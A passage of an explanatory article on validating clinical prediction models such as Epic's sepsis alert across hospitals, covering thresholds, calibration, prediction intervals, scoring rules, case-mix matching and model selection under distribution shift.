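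The sepsis rates in the first table don't reproduce the published shares, most noticeably for Michigan, where they give 18% instead of 13%. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet. They then excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, because the model had given them no usable score. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, 15% of Oregon's, 10% of Emory's and 20% of MetroHealth's. The remaining rates were 4.1%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.8%, respectively, which reproduce the published shares apart from rounding.

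Excluding these cases is a fair way to judge the model, but a hospital cares about all its sepsis patients. If the excluded cases count as missed, the alert caught about 42% of cases at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth. That is a range of 12 points, compared with about 60% at every hospital when the cases are excluded. The differences between hospitals come partly from how quickly each one runs blood tests.

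### One threshold for the whole network

A single threshold is easier to teach and maintain, especially if nurses move between hospitals. But if all four health systems had used Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed every patient with sepsis whose score peaked between 14 and 36, on top of the 40% it was already missing. If all had used 14, nurses at Emory and MetroHealth would have received alerts about many more patients, most of them without sepsis.

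Some of this spread may come from the tuning, which can change the scale of the scores, so a network running one fixed version might need thresholds that are closer together. The Tufts results suggest the problem would remain, because one untuned version with a single threshold of 25 behaved very differently across age groups there.

| Age | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged per 100 |
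|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 1 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 10 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 35 |

Suppose 50% of one hospital's patients are over 69 and 10% are under 34, while at another 10% are over 69 and 40% are under 34. If the Tufts rates held at both, the same threshold would flag 22 of every 100 patients at the first hospital and 9 at the second. Sensitivity would be 65% at the first and 59% at the second. Nurses at the first would have more than twice as many alerts per patient to answer, which a network that looked only at sensitivity would miss.

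The best threshold can also vary within a health system. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that a score of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity across all encounters. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best score was 18, and the alert would still flag 36% of them. Before choosing a threshold, a network should work out how many alerts each hospital would get.

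### Good ranking with wrong risks

A model can rank patients equally well at two hospitals and still predict risks that are badly wrong at one of them. Similarly, EuroSCORE kept its ability to rank patients over the years while its predicted risks became far too high.

Van Calster and colleagues use an ovarian tumour study to show how patients' ages vary. The study covered 17 centres in seven countries and tested models that estimate whether a tumour is malignant. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the others. The models ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

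Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at the cancer centres, and nothing in the patients' records explains why malignancy is rarer elsewhere. The odds of malignancy are 26 to 74 at the cancer centres and 10 to 90 at the others, about a third as high. Patients at the other centres would then have about a third of the odds of malignancy that cancer-centre patients with the same scan have.

| Predicted risk | Actual risk at the other centres |
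|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 60% | 32% |

The order of the patients is unchanged, and so is the AUROC if the spread of predicted risks is the same. But a doctor who refers everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more would refer some patients whose real risk is 3%.

The real gap should be smaller, because malignant tumours tend to look different on a scan and the model already accounts for that. ADNEX, one of the best models in the study, also uses the type of centre as an input. Even so, the original report, *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (2020), found that performance varied between centres, particularly in calibration. ADNEX had an overall AUROC of 0.94, and its predicted risks were on average only slightly too low.

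Evaluators usually measure calibration in three ways. They divide the number of cases that occurred by the number the model predicted, which should give 1. They calculate the *calibration slope*, which should also be 1 and falls below 1 when the model's high predictions are too high and its low predictions too low. They also draw a *calibration curve*, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk. The curve is the most informative because a model can predict the right total while being wrong for both low-risk and high-risk patients.

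A single calibration curve drawn from all hospitals together can hide errors in opposite directions. In *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025) propose methods to address this and test them on the ADNEX model with data from 2,489 patients. The share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% across centres. One method fits a smooth curve for each centre, averages the observed frequencies across centres at each of 100 levels of predicted risk, and draws a band showing where a new centre's curve is likely to lie. The researchers argue against calling a model "well calibrated" based on the average curve alone, because that curve may show risks that are too high while the model underestimates risk at some centres.

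In their simulations, ignoring the differences between centres gave considerably worse average curves. For a centre with few cases, they recommend a second method that fits all the centres together, so the small centre's curve uses data from the others too. This makes the curve steadier but pulls it towards the average, which could make a real problem at an unusual centre look smaller.

Epic's sepsis score is also difficult to interpret, because a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and found that they differed from the observed frequency of sepsis by an average of 0.05, or five percentage points. That gap is larger than the 2.9% of encounters that involved sepsis. For a score like this, each hospital can report the percentage of patients in each score band, such as 20 to 29, who had sepsis. If that percentage is 5% at one hospital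 and 15% at another, the same score indicates a different risk at each.

### The average, the worst site and the next hospital

Pooling data from the four Epic health systems would give 9 to 10 alerts per 100 patients, and about one in five would be correct. Michigan had alerts at twice that rate, and a smaller share of them were correct. MetroHealth would have the most influence on the pooled figure because it supplied 46% of the encounters.

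Averaging the hospitals' own results is better but can also mislead. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The average ratio of predicted to actual cases was almost perfect at 1.02, but the 95% prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72. The model could therefore predict less than half the true number of cases in some places and more than double in others.

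The prediction interval for the English general practices depended on τ, the standard deviation between practices. A network has to estimate τ from its own hospitals' scores. Suppose eight hospitals, each with 200 sepsis cases, have AUROCs of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.68.

1. Convert each AUROC to the logit scale. The average is 1.36, which converts back to 0.80.
2. Calculate the variance of the eight converted scores, which is 0.081.
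3. Subtract the part due to chance. With 200 cases, each converted score has a standard error of about 0.12, so chance contributes 0.014. The remaining 0.067 is the variance between hospitals, and its square root, τ, is 0.26.
4. Calculate the squared standard error of the average, 0.081 ÷ 8 = 0.010.
5. Combine the two: 1.36 ± 2.45 × √(0.067 + 0.010).

*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives this formula. The multiplier is 2.45, from the t-distribution, instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only eight hospitals. Converted back to the original scale, the interval is 0.66 to 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, which describes only the average, is 0.76 to 0.83.

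The eighth hospital needs separate attention because the gap between its AUROC of 0.68 and the other hospitals' scores is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 cases, its margin of error is about 0.04 either way. Evaluators should always report the worst site's score and number of cases, because small hospitals can score low by chance. Among 20 hospitals with 50 cases each and the same true AUROC of 0.80, the lowest score would typically be about 0.73.

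The prediction interval is itself uncertain. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends also giving a confidence interval for τ, because a prediction interval doesn't show how imprecise the estimate of τ is when there are few sites. For the eight hospitals, the confidence interval for τ is 0.15 to 0.57. If τ is 0.15, 95% of hospitals would have an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.84. If τ is 0.57, the range would be 0.56 to 0.92. For the four Epic health systems, the formula gives a prediction interval of 0.49 to 0.98 for a fifth system, which is too wide to help anyone decide whether to buy the model.

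Another common statistic, I², is the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain. Patel and colleagues found an I² of at least 93% for every Epic tool whose results they combined. With tens of thousands of patients at each site, chance explains very little of the variation, so I² can be near 100% even if the sites differ by too little for a nurse to notice. The prediction interval is more useful because it is in the same units as the performance score.

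### Scoring rules that change the answer

Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so evaluators have to decide what counts as one prediction. They can score *per encounter*, using one number for each hospital stay, usually the highest score before sepsis began. They can also score *per prediction*, using the scores throughout the stay and checking for each one whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

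The Tufts researchers measured performance per encounter and per prediction on the same patients. For the per-encounter result, they took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if the patient never had sepsis. For the per-prediction result, they started two hours after admission and, every hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours.

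| | Per encounter | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Scoring per encounter overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alerts that a patient with sepsis set off more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, because half of them went home within 4.7 hours, while half of the patients with sepsis stayed more than 6.8 days. Scoring per prediction, however, can overstate the workload, because a nurse who has already examined a patient may not need to react to every later alert. The Tufts researchers think neither method is sufficient alone.

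Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. A false alert early in the stay could silence the alert that would have come just before sepsis.

Measuring performance per encounter or per prediction can change which hospital looks best. Of the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, Oregon had the highest share of correct alerts per encounter. But when each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours, staff at Oregon would have had to answer 60 alerts to find one case, compared with 24 at Emory and 43 at MetroHealth.

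The evaluation method can also change how much performance a model appears to lose at a new hospital. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a neural network trained on intensive-care patients in the Boston database MIMIC-IV and applied unchanged to 40,132 stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Evaluated on hourly predictions of sepsis within the next six hours, it had an AUROC of 0.84 on held-out Boston patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

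A patient without sepsis has no onset, so the researchers had to decide where that patient's record should end. They first used the whole stay, up to seven days, including the hours before discharge, when a low risk is easy to predict. When they cut each of these records at a time taken from a patient with sepsis, the Boston score fell by 0.06 and the Berlin score barely changed, which narrowed the gap to 0.11. Some of the remaining gap may come from the definition of sepsis, because the Berlin data had no laboratory cultures and the researchers identified infections from at least three days of antibiotics.

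In the same study, a threshold that caught 80% of upcoming sepsis produced 2.5 false alarms an hour for every ten patients without sepsis in Boston and 5.5 in Berlin. Muting repeat alarms for four hours cut the rates to 0.6 and 1.4, but Berlin's nurses would still have had more than twice as many false alarms as Boston's.

The definition of sepsis matters just as much. The share of correct alerts and the AUROC both varied across the three definitions that Dutta and colleagues compared. With the threshold chosen the same way each time, 11.4% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, which researchers mostly use, 6.8% under Medicare's definition for hospital quality reports, and 5.9% under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. Medicare's definition gave the highest AUROC but a much lower share of correct alerts than Sepsis-3, because fewer patients met Medicare's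 definition.

Studies that use Sepsis-3 can still apply it differently. Wong and colleagues looked for a two-point rise in SOFA, an organ failure score based partly on laboratory results, while Tufts looked for the same rise in a shorter bedside version. Dutta and colleagues measured time from the first culture or antibiotic, whereas Wong and colleagues measured it from when the patient met all the criteria, so the same alert could count as early in one study and late in the other.

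A network should therefore write down the following rules and apply them identically at every site, preferably by running the same program:

- which patients count, and what happens to those who develop sepsis before the model can score them
- the definition of sepsis, down to the laboratory values, and the moment it begins
- whether each stay or each score counts as one prediction, and how far ahead the model has to predict
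- where the record of a patient without sepsis ends
- how long the system mutes repeat alerts

Even identical rules can't remove every bias. In Wong and colleagues' study, clinicians could see the alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires, which would make the alert look more accurate. Sepsis rates in the study stayed in line with earlier ones, which suggests the effect was small.

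### A table for reporting results

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives a 19-item checklist for studies that draw on several hospitals, and it addresses how performance varies between them. A hospital network can put most of what it needs in one table. The example below uses invented results for a sepsis alert that fires at a predicted risk of 6%. The network trained the alert at hospitals A, B and C and tested it on a later year's patients at all five of its hospitals.

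| Hospital | Patients | Sepsis cases | AUROC (95% interval) | Actual ÷ predicted cases | Threshold | Alerts per 100 patients | Correct alerts (share of alerts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal sites** | | | | | | | |
| A | 60,000 | 2,340 | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 1.02 | 6% | 16 | 1,427 (15%) |
| B | 45,000 | 1,755 | 0.84 (0.83–0.85) | 0.97 | 6% | 15 | 1,071 (16%) |
| C | 40,000 | 920 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.90 | 6% | 13 | 469 (9%) |
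| **External sites** | | | | | | | |
| D | 25,000 | 575 | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.72 | 6% | 9 | 299 (13%) |
| E | 6,000 | 54 | 0.75 (0.67–0.83) | 0.55 | 6% | 10 | 20 (3%) |

Sensitivity, the number of correct alerts divided by the number of sepsis cases, is 61% at Hospital A and 37% at Hospital E. Hospital D has the highest AUROC in the network, but the model's predicted risks are too high there, since only 72% as many patients had sepsis as it predicted. The 54 cases at Hospital E are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, but they are enough to show that the predicted risks are too high. The ratio of observed to predicted cases there is 0.55, with a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.72.

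A hospital that will set its own threshold needs a second row. To catch 32 of its 54 cases, Hospital E would have to lower the threshold until the alert flagged about 25 of every 100 patients, and staff would check 46 patients for each case found.

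## Explaining a gap between home and outside hospitals

In the invented results for the five-hospital network, the sepsis alert had an AUROC of 0.83 at hospital A and 0.75 at hospital E, where sepsis occurred in only 55% as many patients as the model predicted. The network can't choose a remedy until it knows the reason for the gap. The model may be faulty. If so, it would also do badly on similar patients elsewhere. E's patients may be harder to rank by risk, so that even the best possible model would score lower there. Or the link between a patient's record and sepsis may be different at E, perhaps because staff treat infections earlier.

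Some faults come from how researchers built the model. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model* compares 18 models that predict how patients fare after a brain injury. The four models from well-conducted studies ranked patients better, on average, in outside tests than in the original tests. The other fourteen, from studies with weak or unclear methods, ranked patients worse on average in outside tests.

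### Checking the records first

Sometimes the gap comes from how hospitals extract their data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes statistical tests that look for groups of patients whose predictions got worse and for the kind of shift responsible. When a model that predicted readmission was moved from one hospital to another, the tests pointed to a difference in patients that lowered accuracy for one group. In fact, the two hospitals had extracted a variable about patients' encounters differently, and this caused the drop. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, the drop was no longer statistically significant.

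A network can catch many such errors by comparing each input's average, range and share of missing values across hospitals. It should also confirm that the hospitals define the outcome the same way. Epic and the University of Michigan defined it differently for the first sepsis model.

### How much harder patients lower the score

A model's AUROC depends on how much risk varies among the patients. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half of a hospital's patients a risk of 2% and the other half a risk of 30%. Its AUROC is 0.76. At another hospital, where it is also perfectly calibrated, it gives half of the patients a risk of 10% and the other half a risk of 20%. The AUROC there is only 0.60, because the patients' risks are more alike.

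Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that separate this effect from errors in the model. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe two of them:

- The *model-based c statistic* is the AUROC the model would have at the outside hospital if all its predicted risks were right. Evaluators take each outside patient's predicted risk and have a computer draw outcomes from it, so that a patient with a 30% risk has the condition in about 30% of the draws. They need at least 100 draws per patient.
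- The *refitted c statistic* is the AUROC after evaluators re-estimate the weight of each predictor on the outside patients. It is roughly the best that a model of this form can do there.

Nieboer and colleagues used one trial of patients with brain injuries to build a model that predicts death within six months from age, movement and pupil reaction. Its AUROC was 0.71 in that trial and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Three of those 14 studies show how the benchmarks work.

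| Study | Actual AUROC | AUROC if the model's risks were right | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SKB | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The model scored 0.68 in both SLIN and SKB. In SLIN, this was close to the highest score its predicted risks allowed, so the patients were more alike than in the original trial. In SKB, the patients were varied enough for a score of 0.75, so the model's weights were wrong for them. In APOE, the three predictors were more closely linked to death than in the original trial.

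An unchanged score can also hide a problem. In one set of simulations, Nieboer and colleagues made the outside patients more varied and the predictor's effect a third weaker. The two changes cancelled out, leaving the AUROC at 0.92 in both datasets. The model-based benchmark was 0.96, which revealed the weaker effect. Another method, which shuffles patients between the two datasets and produces a single p-value, did not detect the problem in at least 97% of these simulations.

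### Telling two groups of patients apart

A membership model, which predicts whether a patient came from the development data or the outside hospital, measures how different the two groups are. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, use both the predictors and the outcome as its inputs. They tested the idea on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which they built from 1,295 primary care patients. The clot model had an AUROC of 0.79 on those patients, 22% of whom had a clot.

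| Outside patients | Membership model's AUROC | Patients with a clot | Clot model's AUROC | Clot model's predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 791 in primary care | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 | Too high |
| 1,028 in primary care | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 | About right |
| 1,756 in secondary care | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 | Too low |

The 791 patients were nearly indistinguishable from the development patients, so this test shows only that the model works on similar people. The other two groups were clearly different, and the model ranked patients by risk more accurately within them than within the development group because the predicted risks were more spread out.

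The link between the predictors and clots was different in the secondary care patients. Only 52% had an abnormal result on the D-dimer, a blood test that helps detect clots, compared with 69% of the development patients. The model therefore predicted fewer clots, but clots were just as common. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked predictors that mattered in this setting.

Evaluators match each kind of error to a repair. If predicted risks are all too high or all too low, they can change the model's intercept, the constant that sets its overall level of risk. For the 791 patients, this cut the predicted odds by about 40%, so a predicted risk of 20% became 13%. If the high and low predictions are too far apart or too close together, evaluators can rescale them with the calibration slope. If errors differ from predictor to predictor, they have to re-estimate the weights or add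 predictors.

A hospital that buys a model usually can't see the patient records the vendor used to develop it, so it can't fit a membership model. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the average and spread of their model's predictions on the logit scale, so that an outside hospital can compare them with its own.

### Matching outside patients to the home population

Both tools describe the outside patients as a group. In the Dutch heart-valve study, Azizmalayeri and colleagues sort them individually, starting from where staff will use the model.

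If only the development hospitals will use the model, testing it at an outside hospital is a way to probe its weaknesses. Evaluators check whether it does as well on outside patients as on matched internal ones, and how quickly it gets worse as patients become less familiar. If the outside hospital will use the model, all of its patients count, so evaluators start with the ordinary external score and then compare scores for familiar and unfamiliar patients.

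To measure familiarity, the researchers use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record and then rebuilds it. To compress well, the network has to learn which values go together. For example, creatinine in the blood usually rises as the kidneys' filtering rate falls, so the network can store one number and estimate the other from it. If a patient has high values for both, the rebuilt record will be wrong, even though neither value is unusual alone. The difference between the original and rebuilt records is the *reconstruction error*.

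The membership models that Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise use a straight-line boundary, which can mislead. If the development patients are 80 years old on average and the outside patients 75, a simple membership model treats older age as a sign of belonging to the development data, so it would rate a 100-year-old as more typical of that data than an 80-year-old. In their simulation, logistic regression made this kind of mistake, while the autoencoder's similarity score fell steadily with distance from the development data. The autoencoder needs only development records for training, so a vendor could send it to hospitals with the clinical model without sharing the records.

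To match the groups, evaluators weight each outside patient:

weight = similarity to the development data ÷ similarity to the outside hospital's own data

Patients who are common at the development hospitals but rare at the outside hospital get more weight, and those with the opposite pattern get less. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues earlier proposed a similar adjustment, based on each patient's probability of belonging to a given dataset, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*. Reconstruction error is not a probability, so the weights only approximate a match. Evaluators should check that the weighted patients have about the same average age, kidney function and other characteristics as the development patients.

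### Why the Brier score splits and the AUROC does not

Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, because the overall score is the average of the separate groups' scores, weighted by group size.

| | Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 14 | 36 | 50 |
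| Brier score | 0.019 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | Between 0.36 and 0.80 |

The overall Brier score at the outside hospitals is 0.7 × 0.019 + 0.3 × 0.100 = 0.043. Each patient contributes one squared error and belongs to one group, so the overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. Suppose only 10% of patients at the development hospitals are unfamiliar. After matching the outside patients to that mix, the outside score is 0.9 × 0.019 + 0.1 × 0.100 = 0.027. If the internal score is also 0.027, the difference in patient mix explains the whole gap.

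The AUROC is based on pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs here, and in 28,392 of them (60%) the two patients are in different groups. The group AUROCs don't measure how the model ranks the patients in those pairs. If the model gives every unfamiliar patient a higher risk than every familiar one, it ranks 24,696 of those pairs correctly, and the overall AUROC is 0.80. If it gives every familiar patient the higher risk, it ranks only 3,696 correctly, and the overall AUROC is 0.36.

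The Brier score also has a drawback, which is that it depends on each group's death rate. Giving every patient their group's average risk would score 0.020 for the familiar patients and 0.106 for the unfamiliar ones, so most of the difference between the groups in the table comes from their death rates. Evaluators should report this baseline beside each group's score. In the Dutch study, the AUROC also differed between familiar and unfamiliar patients, which suggests that death rates don't explain the whole difference there.

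### The five Dutch hospitals

In each round, Azizmalayeri and colleagues fitted a logistic regression model to 80% of the development patients and calculated the internal score on the remaining 20%. The table shows the results for each hospital when it was the outside one.

| Outside hospital | Deaths within 30 days | Gap between internal and external scores | Gap after matching | Unfamiliar patients |
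|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Many |
| 2 | 3.2% | Little or none | – | Few |
| 3 | 3.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Few |
| 4 | 3.9% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Many |
| 5 | 2.7% | Yes | Still there | Many |

The gap at hospital 4 came mainly from its mix of patients, though an ordinary external test would suggest that the model transfers poorly. Errors rose sharply only among the least familiar tenth of patients, so the other four hospitals can keep using the model if they withhold predictions for very unusual patients. Hospital 4 would have to adapt the model first, because many of its patients are unfamiliar.

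Matching didn't close the gap at hospital 5. The researchers attribute this to its lower death rate, 2.7% compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Weighting its patients to resemble the others raised the rate only to 2.8%. Patients with similar records may therefore have had a different risk of dying at hospital 5, which matching on records can't correct for.

Chance could also explain much of this. Hospital 5 had about 45 deaths among 1,672 patients, and a rate of 3.4% would have meant about 57 deaths. A shortfall of 12 is within the normal range of variation for numbers this small.

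If the relation between the recorded data and the outcome really does differ between hospitals, the cause may lie outside the record. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists standards of care, the intensity of follow-up and unmeasured biological differences as possible causes. Recording habits can have the same effect, according to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025). If one hospital measures lactate in everyone and another only in patients who worry the doctors, a missing lactate is reassuring at the second hospital but means little at the first. Even if the patients and their illnesses were identical, the recorded data and their relation to the outcome would differ.

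A gap that remains after matching can also mean that the model is faulty, but results from one outside hospital aren't enough to tell. Evaluating the model at internal and outside hospitals together helps identify the cause. An overfitted model should also do badly on held-back patients at the internal sites. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital, should do well at the internal sites and badly at most outside ones, even after matching. If the gap remains at only one of several outside hospitals, the cause is more likely to be local.

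### Nine hospitals and the first Epic sepsis model

Another approach is to test one model at many hospitals and look for features that go with poor scores. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) did this for the first Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's figures from the study's researchers.

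| Encounters with sepsis | Encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 172,929 | 0.72 |
| 4.8% | 34,065 | 0.72 |
| 5.2% | 40,571 | 0.66 |
| 6.5% | 33,958 | 0.60 |
| 7.2% | 54,206 | 0.69 |
| 7.7% | 64,154 | 0.69 |
| 8.2% | 74,963 | 0.70 |
| 12.0% | 233,875 | 0.54 |
| 12.1% | 97,996 | 0.56 |

A higher sepsis rate doesn't lower the AUROC by itself. It probably indicates that a hospital has sicker patients, since the model also did worse where cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. According to the University of Michigan, the researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in such patients, and that these models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

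A study within a single hospital fits this explanation. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that difference may reflect the number of patients in each department, since weak associations are harder to detect in small groups.

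The pattern across the nine hospitals depends heavily on the two where 12% of encounters involved sepsis. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80 for all nine, but only −0.21 without those two. Nine hospitals are also too few to show whether sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses matters most, because a hospital with more of one may have more of the others. The second version of the model also did better at the two health systems with less sepsis, as Wong and colleagues found, but that adds only four more results.

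The comparison doesn't show whether the sicker patients were harder for any model to rank or whether this model had the wrong weights for them. The benchmark values could help answer this if each hospital first converted Epic's score into a probability.

### From pattern to action

The table assumes that the hospitals have already ruled out differences in data extraction and in the definition of the outcome.

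| Pattern | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking is close to the benchmark, but predicted risks are all too high or too low | A different underlying level of risk | Recalibrate |
| The gap closes after matching, and few outside patients are unfamiliar | Case mix | Use the model, but withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients |
| The gap closes after matching, and many outside patients are unfamiliar | Case mix | Keep using the model at home; retrain it before using it at the outside hospital |
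| The gap remains at one outside hospital, and refitting raises the AUROC | A different link between predictors and outcome | Retrain with that hospital's data |
| The gap remains at most outside hospitals | A shortcut or another fault in the model | Do not deploy, and investigate the model at home |
| Ranking is poor, and refitting doesn't help | The predictors carry too little information there | Do not deploy at that hospital without better predictors |

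Withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients is safe only when there are few of them and staff can assess them another way. In the hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, it would leave 30% of patients without a score, including 36 of the 50 who died.

Recalibrating a model requires local patients with known outcomes, and the hospital should test the recalibrated model on different patients. Otherwise the model will look better than it is, because it is being tested on the same outcomes used to recalibrate it.

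### Where these methods can mislead

Azizmalayeri and colleagues set their cut-off at the 90th percentile, so about 10% of the development patients also count as unfamiliar. An outside hospital is unusual only if its share of unfamiliar patients is well above 10%. A cut-off at the 95th percentile would make the unfamiliar group smaller and more extreme, so evaluators should show how the results change with the cut-off.

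Dividing patients into subgroups also leaves few deaths in each. The five Dutch hospitals each had about 45 to 81 deaths, so when the researchers divided a hospital's patients into tenths by similarity, each tenth had only five to eight deaths on average. The sharp rise in errors in the last tenth at hospital 4 could be partly due to chance.

Collecting data from more outside patients doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because the model's weights are estimates. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) separate uncertainty in the weights from uncertainty due to the outside sample in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*. In their case study, uncertainty in the weights accounted for 12% of the uncertainty in the Brier score but 78% of the uncertainty in the calibration slope. A larger outside sample would therefore remove a much larger share of the uncertainty in the Brier score than in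 the slope.

Like estimating performance from summary statistics, matching can't make up for kinds of patient missing from the data.

Finally, an autoencoder that uses only patients' records can't detect a difference in how hospitals label the outcome. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions of sepsis on the same records and got different AUROCs for one model, but each patient's reconstruction error would have been the same under all three. If two hospitals used different definitions, matching would leave a gap that looked like a faulty model or a difference in the patients' real risk. To check whether labeling explains the gap, the network could have one team review a sample of charts from both hospitals under a single definition and compare the results with each hospital's own labels.

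## Choosing a model when the two settings disagree

A hospital network that has explained the gap between its hospitals often has several models to choose from, such as the alert it already runs, a retrained version and a vendor's product. The choice is easy when one model scores best everywhere, as often happens. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on test data that resembled their training data and on data that didn't. Accuracy on one usually rose with accuracy on the other, in a nearly straight line. If clinical models always behaved this way, a network could pick the model that scored best at the internal hospital and expect it to be the best at external ones, even if every model scored lower there.

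However, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on data like their training data had lower accuracy on other data, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*. Among Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks, too, the one with the highest internal score had the lowest score at Indiana. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if a shortcut helps in both settings, the two scores rise together, and the benchmark can't reveal which models rely on the shortcut.

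Even a strong overall correlation between internal and external performance may not be enough for a hospital network to choose a model. Internal and external AUROC can correlate strongly across a hundred models ranging from 0.60 to 0.90, while the best five, all within 0.02 of each other at the internal hospital, rank in almost any order at another hospital.

Fairness can change between settings too. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the models with the smallest differences in error between patient groups at internal hospitals were often not the fairest at external ones. A hospital network that wants to limit these differences has to measure them at both internal and external sites.

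### Why home patients alone can pick the wrong model

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, a group of patients held back for this purpose. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared choosing a version using held-back patients from the training hospitals with choosing one using patients from a separate hospital reserved for validation.

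In one experiment, the researchers added a misleading variable to the records. It was a copy of the true outcome, flipped for some patients, and the share flipped differed between hospitals. In the version where this variable was the strongest predictor during training, the shares were 0%, 10% and 20% at the training hospitals, 50% at the hospital used to choose the model, and 90% at the test hospital. The table compares a model that uses only this variable with a hypothetical model that ignores it and is right 75% of the time at every hospital.

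| Model | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Accuracy at the hospital used for choosing | Accuracy at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the misleading variable | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Ignores it | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Developers who compared the models on patients from their own hospital would keep the first. A larger sample from that hospital would only make them more confident in this choice, because the variable predicts the outcome there. If they used scores from the separate hospital, they would choose the second model.

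Zhang and colleagues also tested eight training methods, seven of them designed to help models work at unseen hospitals. On chest X-rays, none of the seven was consistently much better than the eighth, which pools all the training data. On intensive-care records, some did slightly better, but only when the misleading variable was strongly predictive. They also cite earlier work on a benchmark of coloured digits, where most of the gains from such methods disappeared once researchers stopped using the test data to choose between versions. So developers need separate hospitals for training, for choosing between versions and for testing.

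### Training for stability across hospitals

A more recent study had some success with a method that penalises a model for being wrong in different directions at different hospitals. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. *Anchor regression* fits a linear model by minimising this quantity:

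loss = sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over databases of [n × (average error)²]

An error is the actual value minus the predicted value, and n is the number of observations in a database. When γ = 1, the second term is zero, leaving ordinary regression. A larger γ increases the penalty on a model that predicts too high on average at one hospital and too low at another.

Suppose there are two databases with 100 patients each.

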